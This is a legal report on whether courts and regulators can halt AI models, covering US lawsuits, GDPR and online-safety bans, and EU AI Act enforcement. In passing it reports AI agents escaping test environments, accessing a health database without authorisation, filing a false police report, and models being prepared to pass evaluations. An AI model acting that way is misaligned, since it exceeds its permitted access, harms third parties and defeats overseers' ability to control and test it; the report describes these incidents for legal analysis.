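American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its output. The mother also wanted the company to stop training on her son's data. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never ordered the company to change or withdraw the app.

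The parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 brought *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco. They asked the court to order age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and audits by an independent monitor, but did not ask it to take ChatGPT off the market. The court does not appear to have ruled on these requests or on whether ChatGPT is a product.

In October 2026, OpenAI argued to a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product, in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The *Garcia* ruling helps the claimants but does not bind other judges. Even if more judges follow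 it, a defect in an app's design normally calls for a change to the app, and the developer could keep using the underlying model elsewhere.

### Asking a court to halt development

Plaintiffs who want to stop development itself have turned to public nuisance, a legal claim against anyone who unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, such as health or safe passage. Governments have long used it against polluting factories. It suits a dangerous model better than product liability does, because the plaintiff does not have to show that the model is a product, and the usual remedy is a court order to end the nuisance.

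States disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable under it for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was hazardous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to a drug company's sale of opioids, partly because the products were lawful.

California's Unfair Competition Law provides a second route. It lets a court stop anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in an unlawful business practice, so a plaintiff can challenge a model that a company is only planning. A practice can be unlawful because it breaches another law, including the law of nuisance.

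Four main efforts in 2026 rely on these theories.

| Claimant | Court | Legal theory | Order sought | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general, against OpenAI and Sam Altman (June; injunction motion in September) | State court, Highlands County | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn, public nuisance | No new models without outside guardrails and approval | No reported ruling on the motion |
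| Eight other states, against OpenAI (October) | Each state's own courts | Consumer protection, public nuisance | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values; changes to ChatGPT; penalties | No reported ruling |
| Four nonprofits, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (12 November) | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair Competition Law, based on public nuisance | A freeze on developing or deploying more capable models | No reported ruling |
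| California's attorney general, against OpenAI (16 November) | San Francisco Superior Court | Public nuisance, Unfair Competition Law | An end to the unlawful practices; damages | No reported ruling |

Florida has spent much of its time on procedure. In July, the state was trying to move its case against OpenAI from federal court back to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). It succeeded in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later it filed its injunction motion, which was still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

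The motion would require independent approval and guardrails for any new model, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). No American law specifies who could give that approval, so the judge would in effect have to create a licensing system for one company. Florida's attorney general points out that Altman has called for a slowdown, and describes the motion as a rare one that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. But OpenAI has said it wants rules for the whole industry, and it can support those without accepting that it should stop alone.

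Besides the freeze on more capable models, the nonprofits want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such models, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also call building artificial general intelligence an unlawful business practice, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains. A judge would need some way to decide whether a new model was more capable than the last, and developers measure capability in conflicting ways.

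Earlier lawsuits of this kind achieved little. In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to freeze development of OpenAI's products until the company met conditions that included setting up an independent council to approve the products' uses, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. The plaintiffs dropped the case that September. In 2025, a Hawaii resident sued to keep ChatGPT out of his state until OpenAI could demonstrate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, as the plaintiff recounts in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

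### Standing, imminence and proof

A plaintiff needs standing, a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That claim has a better chance in a California court than in a federal one. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it spends staff time countering a practice that threatens its mission, as long as that time was not spent merely preparing to sue. The US Supreme Court took a much stricter view of such spending in 2024. State attorneys general avoid most of the standing problem because they sue on behalf of the public.

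The harm must also be imminent, or at least probable enough to justify an order before it happens. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of harm was not enough. It added that an order against the US government would not stop a machine under European control. The AI companies can similarly argue that foreign developers could carry on during a freeze.

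But the plaintiffs now have better evidence than the collider's opponents did. Physicists said the collider was safe, whereas the heads of several AI companies have warned of catastrophe, and some harm has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police among the acts of AI agents. The executives' warnings may also help to prove that the companies knew of the danger, which was important in the lead paint case, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular model is dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI goes very badly at 25 per cent, but this is a guess about the technology's whole future, and a judge needs evidence about the systems that the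 order would stop.

Courts have occasionally stopped a new technology before it did any harm. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the University of California from spraying genetically engineered bacteria on a potato field, and an appeals court upheld that part of the order. The plaintiffs won because a federal agency had approved the experiment without properly assessing its environmental effects, and they did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. Training a private AI model requires no federal approval, so opponents could not challenge it on the same grounds.

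Private plaintiffs in California must also normally post a bond when they win a preliminary injunction, to cover the defendant's losses if the order later proves unjustified. The bond for a freeze on five of the world's largest AI developers could run to billions of dollars. The nonprofits could wait for a permanent injunction after trial, which needs no such bond, but the companies would keep building models in the meantime. California judges may also decline to grant an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to decide complex economic policy or do a regulator's job, as a freeze on a whole industry probably would.

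California's suit avoids many of these difficulties. The state does not have to post a bond or prove that it has lost money, and it can focus on what has already happened. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were strictly controlled, but has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. That is a fair complaint about policy but a weak defence to a nuisance claim, because a defendant is not excused by others causing the same kind of harm.

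California has asked the court to stop the practices behind these incidents, according to Celebitchy's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risk from automated agents*. If the state wins, the most natural order would require OpenAI to isolate its test systems and monitor its agents. Such an order would halt training only if OpenAI could not meet those conditions.

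## When have privacy and online safety regulators stopped an AI model?

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would stop offering ChatGPT there immediately, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). Privacy regulators in several countries have since halted AI services or training within days or weeks. In January 2026 some governments did the same under their laws on illegal content, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok created sexualised images of real people. In all these cases the authorities objected to the handling of personal data or to harmful content, not to what a model might help someone build or attack.

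### How a ban on processing works

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. Developers usually process personal data both when they train a model on web pages that mention real people and when users type in details about themselves and others.

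Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national authority impose a "temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The authority has to identify a breach of the GDPR, but it does not have to prove that anyone suffered harm or ask a court first. The company can appeal afterwards. A chatbot has to process what people type in order to answer them, so a ban on processing users' data in effect shuts down the service.

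The Italian authority, the Garante privacy, can act especially quickly because its president can issue an urgent order alone. The order lapses unless the full board ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. Disobeying the order is a crime and can also bring a fine of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The process is slower when a company has its main European office in another EU country, because that country's authority then leads on cross-border cases under the "one-stop shop" system. In an emergency, Article 66 lets another authority act at once to protect people's rights, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. For a lasting measure, that authority can ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, for an urgent binding decision. Norway used this procedure against Meta's targeted advertising in July 2023, and in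 October the Board had the ban extended across the European Economic Area.

### Six interventions

| Target, authority and date | Legal ground | What the authority obtained | Time to compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, 2 February 2023 | No valid legal basis, poor privacy notice, no age checks | Temporary ban on processing data of users in Italy | Due on receipt | Ban suspended on conditions in June 2023; €5 million fine in April 2025 |
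| ChatGPT, Italy, 30 March 2023 | No legal basis for training, no privacy notice, inaccurate data, no age checks | The same | About two days | Service back on 28 April 2023 |
| Meta's training, Brazil, 2 July 2024 | Inadequate legal basis, unclear information, obstacles to objecting, use of children's data | Suspension of training on users' posts, with a daily fine for disobedience | About two weeks | Suspension lifted on 30 August 2024 |
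| X's training of Grok, Ireland, August 2024 | Urgent risk to the data rights of European users | Promise to the High Court to stop using their posts | Days | Promise made permanent in September 2024 |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 30 January 2025 | Missing information about data use, failure to cooperate | Definitive ban on processing data of people in Italy | Partial | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, February 2025 | Unclear privacy notice, transfers of data abroad | Voluntary halt to new downloads | Days | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |

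Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, banned the AI companion app Replika in February 2023. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the order against the app's maker, Luka, relied partly on tests by journalists. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block people who said they were children. After 140 days, the Garante suspended the ban in return for promised improvements. In 2025 it fined Luka, which appealed, and gave the company 30 days to correct its privacy policy and age checks. Users could still get round those checks by giving a false age and editing their profile later, so Replika had operated for almost two years with a version of the fault that had led to the ban. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* describes the 2025 decision as a renewal of the ban, but Garante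 privacy records only the ban's conditional suspension in 2023.

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy sooner. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures and required seven of them by the end of April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, offer to correct or erase false statements about them, and ask users in Italy their age. None of the nine measures required OpenAI to make the model less capable. ANSA (2023) reported on 28 April that ChatGPT was available again. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with improving a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

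The Garante was less successful in punishing OpenAI. It fined the company €15 million in November 2024, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland once the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base, in February 2024. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary for the European Law Blog, argues that the court's reasoning is unpersuasive and leaves a gap in enforcement over ChatGPT's launch.

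The court did not annul the 2023 ban, which the Garante had issued while OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU. The ruling matters more for future bans. A developer without an EU base can face a separate ban from each national authority. Once it has an EU base, authorities in other member states must generally leave the case to the lead regulator or rely on the three-month emergency power.

### What the halts to training achieved

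Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, came closest to ordering a stop to training. It gave Meta five working days, later extended, to show that it had stopped using Brazilians' posts to train generative AI. The fine for not complying was 50,000 reais a day, roughly $9,000, which Meta could easily have paid. Meta complied anyway and also temporarily switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil. The ANPD relented after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object and leave out minors' data.

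The Irish authority had to ask the High Court to suspend X's processing of personal data, which Irish law allows when people's rights need urgent protection. Cross-Border Data Forum calls this the first time a lead regulator used such a power over AI. X agreed to suspend the processing before the court ruled. Two months earlier, the same authority had persuaded Meta, without going to court, to postpone training on the public posts of adult users in Europe. Meta began that training in May 2025, with clearer notices and a better way to object. That month, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction to prevent the training.

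These interventions stopped developers from using particular data, but the developers could still train on other data. In July 2024, while the Brazilian and European pauses were in force, Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time. Grok also stayed in service throughout the Irish case. To prevent a dangerous model from existing, a regulator would have to stop the whole training run, which none of these authorities tried to do.

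### DeepSeek and the limits of a national ban

The cases against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, show how much regulators depend on a company's cooperation. In January 2025, the Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. According to Garante privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority banned the data processing that same day. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported that the app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but that people who had installed it could still use it and the website still worked. Cross-Border Data Forum later described DeepSeek as effectively shut out of the Italian market, which overstates the order's effect if the installed app and the website remained usable.

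In South Korea, DeepSeek accepted the privacy regulator's recommendation to suspend new downloads of its app while it brought the app into line with Korean law. Existing users kept their access. Investigators found that the company had sent users' prompts to another Chinese firm without the users' consent. DeepSeek corrected its practices, and downloads resumed after about ten weeks.

Neither measure covered the model itself. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its leading model, so companies in Italy or South Korea could keep using it without sending DeepSeek any data.

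### Can a regulator have the model erased?

After its talks with Meta, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board what should happen to a model when its developer had trained it on personal data unlawfully. The Board answered in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, that this depends largely on whether the finished model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is no more than an insignificant chance that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set or obtain it through ordinary prompts.

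If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful. If it still contains personal data, the authority must judge case by case whether the breach affects the developer's later use of the model. Another company that deploys such a model should make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully.

The authority can punish the unlawful training in any of these situations. It can also order the developer to erase the data concerned. If that is impossible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. Like the FTC's model deletion orders, these orders are based on the misuse of data. The Opinion also gives developers who broke the law an incentive to make their models anonymous, which does not reduce other dangers.

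The Opinion does not bind courts, but they may well follow it. The Tribunale di Roma called an earlier Board opinion soft law but still based most of its reasoning on it.

### The Grok images

Around the turn of 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, found that Grok would alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines followed. All three restored access by early February, after the company gave assurances. A national block can cut off most users within hours, but people can evade it with software that disguises their location, and the model keeps running in other countries.

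Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to keep the most serious kinds away from users, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and remove illegal material quickly once they know of it. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order changes and fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the service, or internet providers to block it. The court can grant these orders on an interim basis before Ofcom finishes its investigation.

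The Act mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share content with each other. It clearly covered X, but it may not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, and Ofcom focused on X rather than xAI. In February the British government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission was investigating whether X had done so before adding Grok's features. It can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover and can order interim measures if users face an urgent risk of serious damage. A platform can be blocked only if the Commission has exhausted its other powers and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives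 or safety. A national court then decides whether to order the block, normally for four weeks at a time.

The Garante took a milder step after an inquiry into deepfakes. According to Garante privacy (2026), it issued a formal warning to people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images. The warning did not require the developers to stop anything.

X had already limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and within a week it said it would stop Grok on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. This was a sensible response to the complaint because the danger came from one feature that the company could restrict. The ability to design weapons is harder to separate from the rest of a model because it draws on the same knowledge of chemistry or biology that makes the model useful to students and researchers.

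### A dangerous model that breaks neither law

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help a small group make a chemical weapon. The developer had a valid legal basis for using the personal data in the training set, and only its staff use the model. A privacy authority would have no breach to base a ban on. If the developer had no European office and didn't offer the model to anyone in Europe, the GDPR might not apply.

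The authority could look for a breach and might well find one, because developers train most frontier models on web pages full of personal details. But the developer could then correct its notices and offer people a way to object to the use of their data, as OpenAI did in 2023, and it would be entitled to carry on with a model as dangerous as before. If the authority kept the ban in place because of the weapon, it would be using its power for a purpose the GDPR does not give it, and a court could annul the order.

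The GDPR contains a modest form of advance review. Before high-risk processing, a company must assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority, which has up to 14 weeks to respond and can ban the processing. A determined regulator might argue that death in a chemical attack is such a risk, but the risk has to come from the processing of personal data, and a model would learn to make a weapon mostly from chemistry papers.

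Ofcom would be in no better position to stop the model. If someone posted instructions written by the model on a social network, the network might have to remove them, for instance under terrorism laws. But that duty applies to content people have posted, not to what a model on a company's own servers could produce.

Privacy authorities would have a stronger case if a model broke into a hospital's systems and copied patient records, which is easy to imagine after the intrusions of 2026. Where the GDPR applied, they could argue that the developer was processing those records unlawfully and order it to stop the tests that caused the intrusion. But the order would still come after the intrusion, and the developer could comply by disconnecting the tests from real networks.

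Legislators could give a safety regulator the same power to issue immediate orders, but the regulator might not be able to use it as quickly. The Garante could confirm that Replika had no age checks just by looking at how people signed up. Showing that a model can help make a chemical weapon requires access to the model, specialist testers and often weeks of work. Without such a law, a regulator could warn the security services and ask the developer to stop voluntarily. DeepSeek agreed to such a request because it wanted to keep its Korean customers, but a developer that uses a model only in-house doesn't have that incentive.

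## What can the European Commission order under the AI Act?

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model because of the danger it poses, and can fine a developer that refuses. A privacy regulator, by contrast, can halt a chatbot for misusing personal data but not for what the model can do. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. By early December it had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model.

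### Which developers the rules cover

The rules bind "providers", the companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. According to the European Commission's guidance, they apply wherever the company is based. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (Article 53). Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54).

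Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that the most advanced capabilities will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless the provider can show that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate smaller models, for example because of their test results or number of users. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

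Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. A provider that has done this work can release a model without the Commission's prior approval. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

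### From an alert to an evaluation

A case can begin with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, and the Commission can also act without one. Companies that build products on a model can also start a case by complaining that its provider has broken the rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

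The Commission's next step is usually to request information. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documents that the Act requires providers to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The article mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, also lets it ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that host the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the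 provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, because a provider that knew which tests they were running could prepare the model to pass them.

The AI Office has no express power to search a provider's offices in a case about a model. But under the 2026 amendments to the Act, it also supervises AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. In cases about those systems, it can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

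### What the Commission can "request"

Under Article 93, the Commission may request three kinds of measure from a provider where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with its basic duties under Articles 53 and 54. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

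Although withdrawal is the strongest measure, it has the loosest condition, because the article does not expressly require an evaluation, or even a breach of the Act, before the Commission orders it. A provider would argue that the Commission cannot need less evidence to remove a model than to ask for better safeguards. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect the Commission to give strong evidence of danger and explain why safeguards would not be enough.

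Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, even though the word "request" suggests that the provider may decline. The fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Article 101 has no lower maximum and applies the same limit to every failure it lists. The lower figures match a separate rule in Article 99 on misleading information about AI systems.

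A request under Article 93 is therefore in effect a stop order, but the Commission cannot carry it out itself, for example by switching off the provider's servers. Nor does the Act clearly allow it to charge a penalty for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but lists only fines among the Commission's powers. A very rich developer could keep selling the model while the Commission prepared its case, but would risk further fines if it continued afterwards.

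It was also unclear whether companies had to answer the requests for information that the AI Office sent in August 2026. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request, though it must not answer one falsely. The AI Act now makes the same distinction between simple and compulsory requests for AI systems, but not for models. Under Article 91, model providers "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, so a company that stayed silent because of the title would be taking a considerable risk.

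### Commitments instead of an order

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, for instance by limiting who can use a hacking feature, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The provider avoids a formal finding against it, and the Commission gets a result sooner than through a contested case.

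Christoph compares this to the commitments that companies offer in EU competition cases. But competition law expressly allows a fine for breaking a commitment. Article 101 of the AI Act allows one for failing to comply with a measure the Commission has "requested", which may not cover a commitment the provider offered. Under the July regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitment, but the Commission might then have to prove the original breach. It would therefore be wise to complete its evaluation before accepting an offer.

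### A case from alert to withdrawal

Suppose an American developer sells access to a model throughout the EU, and outside researchers find that the model can take over electricity grid control systems with little human help. The developer says its safeguards block such requests. The table shows how the case would proceed if neither side gave way.

| Step | Finding needed | What the developer can contest |
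|---|---|---|
| Panel's alert | A majority of the panel has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | Probably nothing in court, because the alert does not bind the developer |
| Request for information | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Whether the request is lawful and no wider than necessary |
| Evaluation | There is a systemic risk to investigate | The decision demanding access; the independence of outside experts |
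| Request for safeguards | The evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern | The test results and whether the safeguards are proportionate |
| Request for withdrawal | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | Whether a milder measure would be enough |
| Fine for refusal | The developer intentionally or negligently failed to comply | The facts, the law and the amount |

The developer's best argument would be that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards and so studied a product nobody can buy. The Commission could answer that customers might bypass the safeguards, and could repeat the tests with the safeguards on. If the safeguards often failed, the case for withdrawal would be strong. If they worked, the Commission might have to settle for monitoring and tighter security around the model's weights.

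Article 94 gives the developer the procedural rights in an older EU law on product checks. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible. Before fining the developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply (the draft rules allowed 14, according to the law firm CMS). The developer also gets access to the Commission's file at that stage.

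The developer normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The developer can challenge any act that has binding legal effects, whatever the Commission calls it, so a request to withdraw a model probably qualifies. The General Court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A lawsuit does not suspend the measure automatically. To get it suspended, the developer would have to convince a judge that it had an arguable case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. EU judges seldom accept lost sales as irreparable, because money can make up for them later. If the developer obeyed the measure while the case was pending, the model could therefore stay off the European market for years.

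### Emergency measures

The steps before withdrawal could take months, and the Act sets no overall deadline. The July regulation lets the Commission act faster. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

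In the grid example, the Commission might find that the developer released the model without properly testing its hacking abilities. If the developer had tested the model well and reported the results honestly, the Commission might have no breach to base an emergency order on, even if the model was just as dangerous.

Interim measures can take months. The Commission opened a competition case over Meta's treatment of rival AI assistants on WhatsApp in December 2025 and ordered interim measures on 9 June 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. In competition law, the Commission must show a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The AI Act requires only a risk of serious damage, which should help the Commission move faster, but evaluating a model may be harder than establishing the terms on which Meta allows rival assistants on WhatsApp.

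The emergency power also has a doubtful legal basis. The AI Act itself does not mention interim measures on models. It authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, and a developer could argue that a power to block a release is too important to count as a detail. The Commission could cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 Court of Justice ruling that it could order interim measures in competition cases although the rules at the time did not mention them. Even if the power is valid, Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the developer for the underlying breach instead.

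### Training, internal use and published weights

The AI Act mainly regulates products on a market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether it covers the intrusions of summer 2026. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials of AI systems and hardly fits a laboratory test that accidentally extended outside the lab.

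Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that its rules already apply during training. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that come from a model's "development", and the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, refer to the model's entire lifecycle. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission interpreted this lifecycle as starting with the first large training run. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also says that the rules cover a model's lifecycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

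The two sets of provisions are consistent if the duties extend back to a model's training once the developer places it on the EU market, or perhaps once it plans to. On that reading, the Commission could ask how the developer secured the model during training and treat poor security at that stage as a breach. Stopping the training itself would be harder, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern supply to customers. The Commission would have to treat a pause in training as a measure to reduce risk, which it can order only after an evaluation. No court has considered whether a pause can count as such a measure. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their release in the region, but Article 92 does not expressly provide for this.

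It is even less certain that the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. According to recital 97, the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read alone, that sentence would cover a powerful model used only internally, but a recital cannot override the articles, which apply to providers that place models on the market.

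The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, treat a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it internally for something essential to a service it sells, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs a service for customers would probably meet this test, but one that only helps engineers design its successor might not.

Whether the Act covers the research model that took part in the July attack, which OpenAI never meant to release, may depend on how it was trained. OpenAI sells other models in Europe, but the duties attach to each model separately. However, the guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model. The Commission would therefore have a good argument that the Act covered the research model if it shared that run with a product already on sale, and a much weaker one if OpenAI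 had trained it from scratch.

The Act clearly covers a developer that publishes a model's weights, because the guidelines count an upload to a public download site as placing the model on the market. An open licence excuses some providers from documentation duties, but not those whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission could ask the developer to take the file down and stop supporting it, but the developer could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Under the guidelines, someone who alters a copy normally becomes a provider with duties of their own only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that.

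A withdrawal is also limited to the EU market. The developer could keep running the model in the United States, and the model could still attack computers in Europe from there.

### The promise in the Code of Practice

Some developers have promised more than the Act clearly requires by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but Meta refused to sign.

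Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, each signatory sets out in advance how much systemic risk it will accept from its models. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It promises to continue a model's development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce them before it proceeds, which may mean holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It must then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

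This commitment explicitly covers development and resembles the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026. Its main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable and whether its model exceeds that level. The AI Office can examine the company's reasoning, because signatories must submit their safety frameworks and a report on each model.

The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code. It could treat the breach as evidence that the company had failed to reduce risks under Article 55, and it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A developer that has not signed the Code must show that it meets the same legal duties in another way.

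The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory that learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send a first report, or two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The deadlines run from when the company learns of the involvement, so they do not apply while an intrusion goes unnoticed, as Anthropic's earliest one did.

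### Enforcement since August 2026

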